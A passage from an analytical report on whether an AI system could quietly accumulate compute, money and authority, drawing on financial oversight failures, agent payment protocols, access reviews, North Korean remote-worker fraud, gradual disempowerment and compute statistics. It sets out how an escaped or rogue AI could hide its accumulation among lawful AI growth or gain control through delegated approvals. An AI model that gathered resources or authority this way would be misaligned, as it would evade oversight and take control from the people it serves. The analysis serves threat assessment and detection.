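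Since November 2021, American dealers have had to report swaps of this type to central databases that the SEC can consult, so in principle officials can now add up the positions. The SEC also proposed requiring anyone with a very large position to disclose it directly. According to AIMA, a hedge fund industry association, the public would have seen these reports too. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 (*Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions*, 2025).

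Banks have ways to combine what they know about suspected criminals. Under one American program, FinCEN can send a suspect's name to almost 14,000 financial institutions and ask whether they have dealt with the suspect. It asked about 6,883 people and companies in fiscal 2025 and received 64,259 positive answers, about nine for each name. This is an effective way to gather scattered information, but investigators need credible evidence of money laundering or terrorism before they can use it. A second program lets institutions share suspicions with each other, but only about 1.4% of suspicious activity reports mentioned it.

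### Warnings that nobody followed up

Investigators may have a name, a specific accusation and the power to demand records, and still fail to establish the truth. Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones while claiming to make steady profits by trading shares and options. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), given to the US Senate by the SEC's inspector general, explains what went wrong at the agency.

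The SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff between June 1992 and December 2008, when he confessed. One complainant submitted versions of the same analysis in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last version listed about 30 warning signs, including an impossible volume of options trading, and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". A hedge fund manager pointed out that nobody could reproduce Madoff's returns. SEC examiners also found internal emails in which employees of another firm had reached similar conclusions from public information.

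The SEC responded with two investigations and three examinations, but it never verified Madoff's trading with an independent third party. In 1992, its staff wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which keeps central accounts of share holdings, but got them from Madoff instead. In a later examination, staff drafted a letter requesting trading data from an industry regulator but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. In another examination, an official contacted a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use for his trades. The institution replied that his account had shown no activity in the period, and the official took no further action.

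The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) concluded that proper follow-up could have exposed the fraud at any time from June 1992. It blamed inexperienced staff, narrow questions and a willingness to accept Madoff's answers, and found no evidence that personal connections had influenced the SEC's work. Two SEC teams examined Madoff at the same time without knowing about each other, until he told one of them.

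That conclusion benefits from hindsight. Kotz's team knew that Madoff was guilty when it began to review the SEC's files, while the original staff did not. Regulators also receive complaints about honest firms. But one request to an outside record keeper would have taken little effort and would probably have been enough. An accusation that a computer program secretly ran a profitable company would sound even less likely than one against a respected financier. Without an easy way to test it, officials might set it aside just as quickly.

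### Payments by AI agents

AI agents can now make payments, which could give investigators better or worse records than before. When an agent pays by card, it uses an account that belongs to a person or company. Visa and Mastercard introduced systems for such payments in 2025. Google published a protocol in which the user digitally signs a "mandate" stating what the agent may buy. Investigators could use these records to find the account holder and check whether a purchase matched the instructions.

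Agents can also pay in stablecoins, digital tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually one dollar each. In 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released x402, a protocol that lets a program automatically pay a website for data or a service. The program pays from a wallet, and anyone who holds the wallet's cryptographic key can spend its contents. Software can create a wallet without showing an identity document.

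Stablecoin payments leave a public record of amounts, times and wallet addresses, but not names. Investigators can often get a name when someone exchanges the tokens for bank money, because exchanges in most large economies have to identify their customers. If a supplier accepts stablecoins directly, investigators depend on what information the supplier collected from its customer. The issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze tokens in a particular wallet, but they first need an alert that identifies the wallet. A US law enacted in July 2025, which takes effect by January 2027, requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens and subjects the issuers to the same anti-money-laundering law as banks.

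The amount of money that agents move is hard to establish. An agent's payment with its owner's card may look like any other card payment in the bank's figures. Blockchain totals can include tests and transfers between one person's wallets. A system that charged one cent per request would need 17.5 billion payments a year, about 550 every second, to cover the rent on 10,000 H100-equivalents. The cloud provider would still send bills for millions of dollars, so the spending might be easier to notice than the income.

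As more businesses use agents, some warning signs will probably become less useful. A bank might once have questioned a small company that made thousands of payments through the night, but an ordinary company with a purchasing agent may soon follow the same pattern. Signed mandates could compensate for this if banks and merchants kept them and compared them with the payments, but an agent that operated its own wallet would not need a mandate.

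FinCEN's public warnings had not yet addressed this problem in fiscal 2025. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* reports that FinCEN released its review of that year in April 2026. The review lists 12 alerts, notices and analyses. Judging by their titles, only one dealt with AI, an alert about criminals who use deepfakes to defraud financial institutions. That kind of fraud concerns whether customers are who they claim to be. Banks' identity checks can confirm who a customer is without showing whether the customer or a program decides how to spend the money. If a company has given an AI agent control of its budget, the bank will find a real customer and a valid authorization. Agent identifiers might help banks tell when an agent is in control.

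## Permissions and decision-making authority

If a company has authorized an AI agent to spend its budget, its bank has no reason to object to the spending. But the authorization is itself a resource, and an AI system could collect many such authorizations without owning chips or a bank account.

Authority is harder to measure than compute or money because it has no unit. A limit on each purchase is a poor measure of authority unless the total is also limited. If a company lets an agent place orders of up to $5,000 without approval, 96 orders a day come to $480,000, the daily rent of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Many other permissions can't be measured in dollars, and simply counting them can mislead, because the right to change other accounts' permissions counts as one item but may matter more than the right to read a thousand files.

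People also give authority willingly, and they give more of it to a system that uses it well. A manager who hands over a tedious approval gains time, so she has less reason to complain than a company that loses chips or money. If the approvals go smoothly, she will probably hand over the next task too. In most cases, a system's authority grows because it is doing its job.

An AI system can have decision-making authority that doesn't appear in any record. A purchasing system might offer a manager three suppliers and describe the advantages of each. The manager chooses and signs, so the files show a human decision, even though the system ruled out every other supplier. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which draws on economic theories of delegation, argues that a system in this position can acquire "real authority even if managers retain formal sign-off".

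How often a manager rejects an AI system's proposals doesn't show which of them is really making the decisions. If she accepts 99 out of 100, the proposals may be excellent or she may have stopped reading them. A company could find out by mixing in deliberately bad proposals, much as airports test baggage screeners with fake images of weapons. This would show whether she was paying attention, but it would not detect a system that offered only reasonable options while always leaving out a particular kind of option.

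### Who reviews the records

| Trace | What it shows | Who normally reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Access records | which accounts can read, change or approve what | system owners, security staff, auditors |
| Delegated approvals | who may sign for whom, and up to what amount | finance staff, internal auditors |
| Budgets | how much each department or project may spend | finance staff, senior managers |
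| Contracts | what the company has promised to suppliers and customers | lawyers, purchasing staff |
| Staffing changes | which jobs have gone, and who now reports to whom | personnel staff, managers, sometimes unions |

If an AI system takes over purchasing, an organization's lawyers may see new standard contracts while its personnel staff see three unfilled jobs, and neither group is responsible for connecting the two. Auditors do look for some dangerous combinations of permissions, such as one person being able both to register a new supplier and to approve payments to it. To apply that rule to an AI agent, they need to know which accounts it uses.

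The usual check on access records is an access review, in which a manager or system owner goes through a list of accounts and confirms that each still needs its permissions. The payment card industry's security standard requires one at least every six months. Companies need these reviews because permissions pile up, which security staff call privilege creep. An employee who moves from payroll to purchasing gets her new permissions quickly, because she can't work without them, but nobody is inconvenienced if she keeps the old ones.

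An agent that moves from project to project could accumulate permissions faster. Suppose it receives 10 a month and needs each for three months. It uses 30 at any time, but after two years without a review it holds 240. If a review every six months removes half of the unneeded permissions, their number eventually settles between 60 and 120. If reviewers remove only a tenth, it climbs towards 600. Even a mediocre review therefore limits the number of unneeded permissions, but the limit depends on how carefully people read the list. A manager responsible for 20 accounts with 50 permissions each has 1,000 decisions to make, and approving them all is the easiest way to finish.

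An access review is meant to remove permissions that an account no longer needs, so a careful reviewer will leave broad access in place if an agent's approved job requires it.

### Accounts held by AI agents

Most of the recent figures come from surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes cloud security. Companies that sell tools for managing software accounts sponsored several of these surveys, so the figures are less independent than they look.

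The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that in one such survey, commissioned by the security company Aembit, 68% of organizations could not clearly distinguish the actions of AI agents from those of people. According to the cybersecurity news site Security Point Break (2026), the answer was that they could not do so "very clearly", which would include organizations that could tell the two apart fairly well. The site also reports that 43% used shared or generic accounts for agents, and that 31% sometimes ran agents under a human user's identity, in which case the access log would record the agent's actions under that person's name.

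The Cloud Security Alliance reports that nearly three quarters of survey respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, partly because an agent that borrows an identity also inherits its permissions. In another survey, commissioned by Strata Identity, only 28% of organizations could trace an agent's actions to a responsible human across all their computing environments, and 21% kept a real-time inventory of active agents (Strata Identity, *CSA Survey Report 2026*, 2026).

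Agents can also remain active after their intended work ends. In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance reported that 82% of enterprises had AI agents they didn't know about, and it identified weaknesses in how enterprises retired old agents. About half (53%) let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier ones. This rule is sensible for a single task, but the $5,000 orders show that many low-risk tasks can add up to a large commitment.

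All these figures are based on what staff believe about their own organizations, and nobody checked the accounts themselves. The sponsors also benefit from alarming answers. But even if only half as many organizations had unknown agents as reported, finding one would be routine. Most presumably belong to employees who forgot to register them, so an unknown agent is very weak evidence that an AI system is gathering authority for itself.

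### North Korean remote workers

There is better evidence about people who gained access under false identities. For several years, North Korean IT workers used stolen or invented identities to get remote jobs at American companies, and sent much of their pay to their government. Their employers gave them salaries and access to internal systems without knowing who they were. An AI system posing as a remote contractor would seek much the same pay and access.

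The cases involve hundreds of companies. From around 2021 to October 2024, one group of workers and helpers used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies, including many in the Fortune 500, according to Asia News Network's *North Korean IT workers fraudulently landed jobs at over 100 American firms*. The scheme cost the companies at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage. In November 2025, the US Justice Department announced five guilty pleas in related cases. Those schemes affected more than 136 companies and earned over $2.2 million for North Korea, according to court filings described in NE Herald's *North Korea's high-tech crime ring busted*. In another scheme, an Arizona woman sentenced in July 2025 had helped workers get jobs at 309 American companies, which brought in more than $17 million over about three years.

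The sums per company were small, averaging about $16,000 in the November cases and $55,000 in the Arizona one. The largest total was $88 million or more over roughly six years, which prosecutors alleged in a December 2024 indictment of 14 North Koreans. That would be enough to rent 10,000 H100-equivalents for about six months.

Prosecutors have published much more about the damage from North Korean tech-worker schemes than about what first raised suspicion. A routine hire at a Houston technology firm led to the discovery of one alleged scheme, according to CBS News' *North Korea duped U.S. companies in tech-worker scheme to fund weapons program*. A Justice Department official quoted in the department's *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted* mentions that some workers stole sensitive business information for extortion, and an extortion demand gives the victim a reason to investigate.

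Investigators with a lead could find many North Korean IT workers at once because the workers shared American helpers. In June 2025, the FBI searched 21 sites in 14 states in about a week and seized about 137 laptops, according to Nextgov's *US unveils multiple operations to shutter North Korean IT worker schemes* (2025). The Justice Department announced that the wider operation led to the seizure of 29 financial accounts and about 200 computers. An AI system that relied on a few human helpers would run a similar risk, since one talkative or careless helper could expose all its jobs.

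These cases support doubts that anyone would notice, at least for small grants of authority. Employers have personnel departments, background checks and a legal duty to verify identity, yet hundreds still paid the wrong person. The known cases also leave out any workers who haven't been caught. But an employer that fails to notice one false programmer on an ordinary salary might still examine a contractor who asks to control $175 million a year. A salary also doesn't double every three months, so a delay of several years did less harm than it would with an accumulation that kept growing.

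### When the owner wants the system to lead

An AI system doesn't need a false identity to gain authority if its owner is eager to give it more work. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to an index of how much of this work the company's models perform. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where an AI system identifies a problem, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use without human involvement. "Leads" means AL4, one level below full automation.

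Mint reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning that the AI did at least large parts of a task under close direction, and that none had reached AL5. The increase from 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August is nearly five doublings. That growth has to slow, because two more doublings would take the share past 100%, but it shows how quickly a company can change who does its work when it wants to.

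The index is a rough measure. Anthropic had its own models rate internal records such as Slack messages, so a model that overestimated AI's part in a conversation would inflate the result. According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, the company plans to let outside evaluators work inside it with access comparable to its employees'. They could check a sample of the ratings. Public evidence about the automation of AI research currently depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", according to *When AI Builds AI* by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

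The index also measures who does the work more directly than who decides what work to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May, a larger share than the 26% it led in August. A system has little authority when it writes code to a person's specification, but it has more when it leads a task, because it then chooses the steps and often decides which results the supervisor sees. With about 30,000 agents working at once on one platform, a supervisor may have little time to consider the steps an agent rejected.

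Here the company has already completed every stage of noticing: it keeps records, draws attention to them, names the system responsible and believes its own figures. The system's authority keeps growing because the people in charge consider the growth useful.

### Losing control without a hidden act

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of society as AI systems gradually take over their work, even if no AI system seizes power or conceals what it is doing. In its account, neither companies nor governments can ignore people's interests for long, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems do the same work better and more cheaply, much of that pressure disappears. A government that can collect its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to citizens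 whose labour it no longer needs.

Changes in one area then make changes elsewhere harder to resist. People who lose their economic roles also lose political influence, and governments may use AI to shape what those people read and believe. Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, adds that bureaucracies and corporations have always had to keep some people healthy and content enough to run them, which gave those people bargaining power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, praises a similar point about culture. Until now, a culture had to keep its people productive, and therefore alive, but it would no longer need to if AI made human labour obsolete.

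Competition might lead people to approve each step. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, an essay that represents only its author's views, describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading systems. One has a team that tries to understand every recommendation before acting on it, and the other simply follows them. If the systems outperform human traders, the second firm makes far more trades and far more money, and careful firms lose business to careless ones. A manager might therefore remove a safeguard that she thought wise. The example leaves out kinds of caution that would slow a firm less, such as checking a sample of trades or limiting losses. Regulators can also impose a check on all firms at once, so that none gains by skipping it.

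Some readers who discussed the paper online thought its argument was missing a step. If each AI system reliably does what its owner wants, they argued, the owner can ask it what is going wrong and how to prevent it. Shareholders would still own the companies, so they thought the likely danger was a few very powerful people using AI systems to carry out their wishes. Duvenaud concedes that reliable AI might be enough, but he expects races to the bottom to remain hard to avoid. A chief executive who sees that her company is doing harm can change its policy, but she can't stop competitors from doing the same harm. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't explain how all the owners would lose their power. If some of them kept it, humans would still have decision-making authority.

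Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the more basic criticism that the paper treats society as a passive onlooker. All the feedback loops it describes reinforce the loss of control. People who lost out to new technology have organized against it before, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812. Jedlička sees early signs of the same in the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers, who demanded rules on the use of AI, and he notes that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may be good at organizing. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, which would make a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

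Jedlička is probably right that the loss of control is unlikely to be smooth, but resistance may not change the outcome. He acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Earlier protesters could also stop work that employers needed, but in the future Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI would have taken away much of that power. By Jedlička's account, they assume that security forces strengthened by AI could hold off a revolt. A strike is most effective while companies still depend on the strikers, but at that point the loss of control may look remote and few people may feel a need to strike.

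### Whether noticing is the right test

Openly delegated authority seems to fall outside the definition of resource accumulation, because people knowingly granted it. But they may have approved each part without considering the whole. If 200 managers each knowingly give an AI system one approval to handle, the company may become unable to operate without the system, though none of them chose that outcome.

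In cases like this, a more useful question is whether people could still take the authority back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a similar standard to humanity as a whole. It defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way to restore it. Depending on AI, or delegating to it for a time, does not meet this definition.

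A company can partly test how hard it would be to withdraw an AI system by running a department without it for a week and recording what goes wrong, who objects, and whether the remaining staff can still do the work. Hospitals already rehearse for computer failures in this way. Repeating the test every year would show whether withdrawal was getting harder, which a list of permissions can't show.

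People may refuse to withdraw an AI system even when they can. The MIRI essay describes a hypothetical hospital that saves 200 lives a week with AI and saved 100 without it. Switching the system off would result in 100 more deaths a week, and few officials would order that because of a danger that experts disputed. The essay also describes how, after Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would be expensive and dangerous, so people voluntarily dimmed their lights for one minute instead.

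Americans in 1931 could hardly do without electricity, but it had not disempowered them, because they still decided what to use it for. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might likewise keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A person who defers to an AI system can still get what he wants, as a patient can by following good advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, does not treat such deference as a problem in itself.

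Besides switching off its AI, the hospital may be able to replace it with another system. The MIRI essay observes that AI is making it cheaper to switch software, which somewhat weakens the essay's claim that people will find each system too important to abandon. A hospital that could change suppliers within a month would keep a good deal of authority, even if its doctors could no longer work without AI. It would keep much less if every supplier used the same underlying model, or if the old system chose its successor.

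## Whether the growth of lawful AI business hides an accumulation

An AI system that gathers chips, money or permissions does many of the same things as a growing AI company. In the year to mid-2026, the world's AI computing power grew by roughly 19 million H100-equivalents, or about 50,000 a day. At that pace, the industry adds 10,000 H100-equivalents, the smallest reference size, about every five hours. An accumulation might therefore go unnoticed among lawful purchases even if every trace of it were recorded somewhere.

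### The reference sizes as shares of the total

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), up from about 12 million in mid-2025. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. A Russian summary, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, so the total had grown from about 12 million to about 31 million by then.

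*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the latest spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 and gets a total of $720 billion to $740 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. The table uses that price per H100-equivalent and a figure of about 485 terawatt-hours for all data centers' electricity use in 2025.

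| H100-equivalents | Share of chips sold by end of 2025 | Share of chips sold by mid-2026 | Share of data center electricity, 2025 | Building cost as share of the four firms' 2026 spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 3% | 2% | 7% |

The cost of building is a fairer comparison with the four firms' spending than the cost of renting, because their budgets mostly go to construction and equipment. A year's rent for 10,000 H100-equivalents would be only 0.02% of that spending. The electricity column keeps the round figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2. The computers there draw 1,246 MW for 1.475 million H100-equivalents, and cooling and other equipment add perhaps a third.

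Nobody could find an accumulation of the smallest size in statistics like these, and even one of the middle size would be smaller than some routine revisions. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion, enough to build 100,000 H100-equivalents, because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Two counts of Amazon's spending in the same quarter differ by $2.9 billion, enough for almost 60,000 H100-equivalents, apparently because one includes finance leases.

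The estimates of chip numbers are no more exact. Epoch AI estimates that between 12 and 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, because new chips take time to install. That range is 4 million wide, four times the largest reference size. Most of the individual estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are also uncertain, with the top of the range about twice the bottom. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel in a world total, but a million H100-equivalents could still fall within the remaining error.

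Hardly anyone looks for a diversion in world totals, so its share of those totals is weak evidence about whether anyone would notice it. People usually notice unusual activity in a bill, a building or a contract, where they compare it with a much smaller total. The owner of a stolen car, for example, reports it even though one car is a negligible share of the world's cars.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025. Ten thousand H100-equivalents would have been 0.6% of OpenAI's 1.74 million and 1.6% of SpaceXAI's 615,000. A hundred thousand would have been 6% and 16%, and a million would have exceeded everything Meta's frontier AI division used. Outsiders could miss a large diversion, since Epoch's 90% range for OpenAI runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI's own staff have the actual figure.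 They would probably notice if 16% of a fleet stopped doing its assigned work, but whether they would notice 0.6% depends on how well they account for each job.

### How growth can hide an accumulation

As the industry grows, an investigator has more innocent cases to rule out. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller language-model companies, firms that run freely available models, and work in fields such as robotics and biology.

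More concentrated ownership of AI computing power does not necessarily make an accumulation easier to find. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, the computing power these five companies did not own grew about sixfold between early 2024 and the end of 2025, from roughly 0.9 million to 5.8 million H100-equivalents. The five companies also rent out much of what they own, so an accumulation could include chips they own too.

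Growth also changes what looks unusual. In September 2024, Colossus 1 in Memphis was the largest AI data center in the world, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The record has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* used a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia to illustrate how far China had fallen behind. The site also had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which was 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. A size that would have attracted worldwide attention two years earlier had become unremarkable, at least for a well-known company.

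Growth rates have also become less informative. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its spending on computing reportedly doubled between the first and second quarters, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. An alarm set to detect an accumulation that doubled every three months would therefore also have flagged Anthropic. However, Anthropic's suppliers knew who it was and journalists reported each new figure, so an unknown company growing as fast would face more questions.

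Managers at companies that use AI now expect higher bills. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports a survey of 180 senior technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. None planned to cut the AI budget, 73% expected to raise it within a year, and many expected to wait years for a payoff. At such a company, neither a rising bill nor a lack of results would seem suspicious. The survey didn't cover how carefully the companies check what they pay for.

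There is less evidence that growth leads people to rush approvals. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that xAI may have started using gas turbines in Memphis before it had permits for them. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks. Faster installation leaves less time for questions, but neither example involves anyone skipping a check on who the customer was.

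### How growth can expose one

Demand for chips has grown faster than supply, so people have more reason to care who is using them. Epoch AI reports that the hourly rental price of AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) finds that demand for tokens, the small units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A provider with a waiting list can ask new customers more questions, and it loses more money when an account doesn't pay. A company whose researchers are short of chips has a reason to find out which jobs are using them.

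A chip shortage can also help an AI system accumulate resources. A system that already controls chips can earn more from them, and a provider may care less about a stranger's background if the stranger offers the highest price. It isn't clear whether a shortage helps accumulation more than it hinders it.

Electricity may be harder to get than chips in some places. Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, the upper figure being about 5% of US generating capacity. Epoch also considers access to power the main influence on where companies build. Rivals competing for the same grid connection have a motive to look into each other's plans, but a request for 10 megawatts would hardly affect a company that wanted a gigawatt.

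Investors have started to question the spending. The big technology companies lost almost $900 billion in combined market value after reporting third-quarter 2026 results, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Google, Amazon and Meta had combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion in that quarter, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large data center operator to announce a spending cut within six months.

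These investors want to know whether hundreds of billions of dollars will earn a return, and 10,000 chips are too few to affect that. But their pressure could matter indirectly, because a company that has to save money checks its bills more carefully. Archegos's banks discovered its true position only when share prices fell, and Madoff confessed during the financial crisis of 2008. A slump in AI spending might likewise expose accumulations that a boom had hidden, especially those that depended on somebody else's budget. An accumulation that covered its own expenses would be less likely to be exposed, unless it also lost customers in the slump.

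Local residents can force attention onto a site, as they did when they complained about xAI's turbines. But that site had its own power plant, which a rented hall with 10 MW of computers might not have. Residents also complain about a data center's effects on its surroundings, and those would be much the same whether it belonged to an AI system or to anyone else.

Outside researchers have kept up with growth at the largest sites. By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 44% of global AI computing power, up from the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten had cited in July, though the two percentages may not be strictly comparable. The concentration of computing power helped, since the five largest sites together have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. Small sites may have multiplied at the same time without anyone counting them.

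AI could make it cheaper to check records. Epoch AI finds that the price of using a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. If the number of invoices, access logs and payments triples every year while the cost of having a model read each one falls ninefold, reading all of them costs a third as much each year as the year before. Volume alone therefore need not overwhelm this kind of monitoring.

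People's time doesn't get cheaper in the same way. If the error rate stays the same, three times as many records produce three times as many false alerts, and human investigators must review whatever the software can't settle. Better models may lower the error rate, but an AI system could also use them to make its invoices look ordinary.

### An absolute amount or a share of the world's compute

If 10,000 H100-equivalents are enough to cause a catastrophe, it doesn't matter that they are only 0.03% of the total. But if an AI system is dangerous only when it can outbid or overpower everyone else, its share of the total matters more, and a fixed amount becomes less dangerous every year. If the total grew 2.6 times a year, 10,000 H100-equivalents would fall from 0.05% of the world's chips at the end of 2025 to about 0.003% three years later.

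A thought experiment about a hedge fund illustrates the case for measuring resources as shares of the total. The fund has a trillion dollars, and a rogue employee leaves with $100 million, one ten-thousandth as much. Each year the employee's money is multiplied by twice as much as the fund's, so the ratio between them halves. Since 10,000 is about 2 to the power of 13.3, the employee needs about 13 years to catch up. An AI system that escaped from a rich developer would start with a similar disadvantage, and people would have years to notice it.

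The phrase "twice as fast" matters a great deal here. If the fund earned 5% a year and the employee earned 10%, the employee would gain less than 5% on the fund each year and would need nearly 200 years. In general, the number of years is

ln(gap) / ln(a / w),

where a and w are the factors by which the smaller and the larger fortune grow each year. If a is no bigger than w, the smaller one never catches up.

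The next table applies this to an accumulation that starts with 10,000 H100-equivalents, while the world total starts at 31 million and keeps growing 2.6-fold each year.

| Doubling time of the accumulation | Time to reach one million | Time to reach a tenth of the world's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7 months | 9 months |
| 3 months | 20 months | 38 months |
| 6 months | 40 months | about 13 years |
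| 12 months | 80 months | never |

If the accumulation doubled every three months, it would have under 1% of the world's compute when it reached a million H100-equivalents. To reach a tenth of the world's compute, it would need more than 60 million, which would draw about 60 gigawatts at present efficiency. That is at least twice what Epoch AI expects all American AI data centers to need in late 2027. An accumulation that grew slowly could reach the absolute threshold of a million within a few years and never come near the relative threshold of a tenth. One that grew very fast would reach both thresholds within a few months of each other, so the distinction would hardly matter.

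The hedge fund example assumes that wealth grows only when its owner reinvests it. But index fund managers came to control trillions of dollars without any special skill at beating the market, because customers handed over their savings. An AI system could gain resources the same way if people entrusted theirs to it. The example also assumes that a richer opponent can protect what it has. But Cortés and Pizarro overthrew empires that had far more people and wealth than they did, though local allies and epidemics helped them greatly.

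The assumed starting gap may also be too large. The employee also knows the fund's trading strategies, which could be worth much more than $100 million to another fund. Similarly, an escaped AI system carries its own weights. Suppose that its developer spent $1 trillion on training it, and that a monopoly on its services is worth $1 trillion to $3 trillion. Suppose also that a rival expects competition to halve the profits and hopes to win 10% to 50% of the market. The weights would then be worth between $50 billion and $750 billion to the rival. A system with $50 billion would have a twentieth of the developer's $1 trillion, and if the gap still halved every year, it would catch up in a little over four years.

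It's doubtful that a system could get such a price. Two sellers of the same product may undercut each other until little profit is left, and a buyer with a working copy has little reason to keep paying. The buyer could also wait for a comparable open model, since the best models with freely downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones by four months in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). After a sale, at least one company would also know what it had bought and from whom, although it might keep quiet because the weights were stolen.

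The companies most likely to hold a large share of the world's compute are already well known. Anthropic and OpenAI together probably had 15% to 20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last, because once these companies used most of the world's chips, spending on AI would have to more than double each year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion a year.

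An AI system that came to direct a company like this would gain the use of the company's share without buying any chips. People who worry mainly about shares therefore have more reason to watch who or what holds authority inside the largest developers than to search for unexplained data centers.

### When less compute does the same work

Researchers who think in absolute amounts disagree widely about which amount is dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in several proposed agreements on AI. Assuming an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, one proposal would prohibit clusters above roughly 10,000 H100s and another those above 100,000. The first would require licenses starting at about 100 H100s and the second at about 1,000, while a third proposal would monitor anyone with more than 16. These rules are meant to prevent the development of dangerous AI, and nobody has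 derived them from a measured point of no return. Still, all the licensing and monitoring limits are below the size at which outsiders can reliably recognize a data center.

Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. Two estimates, both with wide uncertainty, are that the requirement falls about threefold and about sixfold a year. If a dangerous capability needs a million H100-equivalents today, it would need only 10,000 after 4.2 years at the slower rate, or after 2.6 years at the faster one. A project that now needs one of the world's largest data centers could then fit into a building that is hard to tell from its neighbors.

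New hardware has a similar effect. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply that each H100-equivalent needed about 1.6 kilowatts at the end of 2024 and 1.1 a year later. The capacity of a 10 MW building could therefore have grown from about 6,400 H100-equivalents to 9,200 over that year, without any extra heat that might reveal the increase.

The standard measure of compute, the H100-equivalent, also misses some of the improvement. It counts a chip's peak number of simple operations, but running AI agents also depends heavily on memory. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the year when its computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so the average H100-equivalent could support about 1.8 times as many agents as before. These capacities are theoretical. When Epoch AI ran the model Kimi K3 on one of Nvidia's newest systems, the system achieved about half of the calculated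 performance.

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. xAI trained Grok 4 on roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects the largest training run two years later to need about 2.5 million. An AI system that had to train its own successors to keep up with its rivals would have to accumulate more resources each year, making the accumulation easier to notice. It would need less if it only had to run copies of itself or of a model it had downloaded.

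People defending against the system would also have better algorithms. An AI system that could break into most companies' networks in 2026 might fail against the defenses of 2029. In that case, the fall in compute requirements would make the system cheaper to run but no more dangerous. This is less reassuring for harms that are much easier to cause than to prevent.

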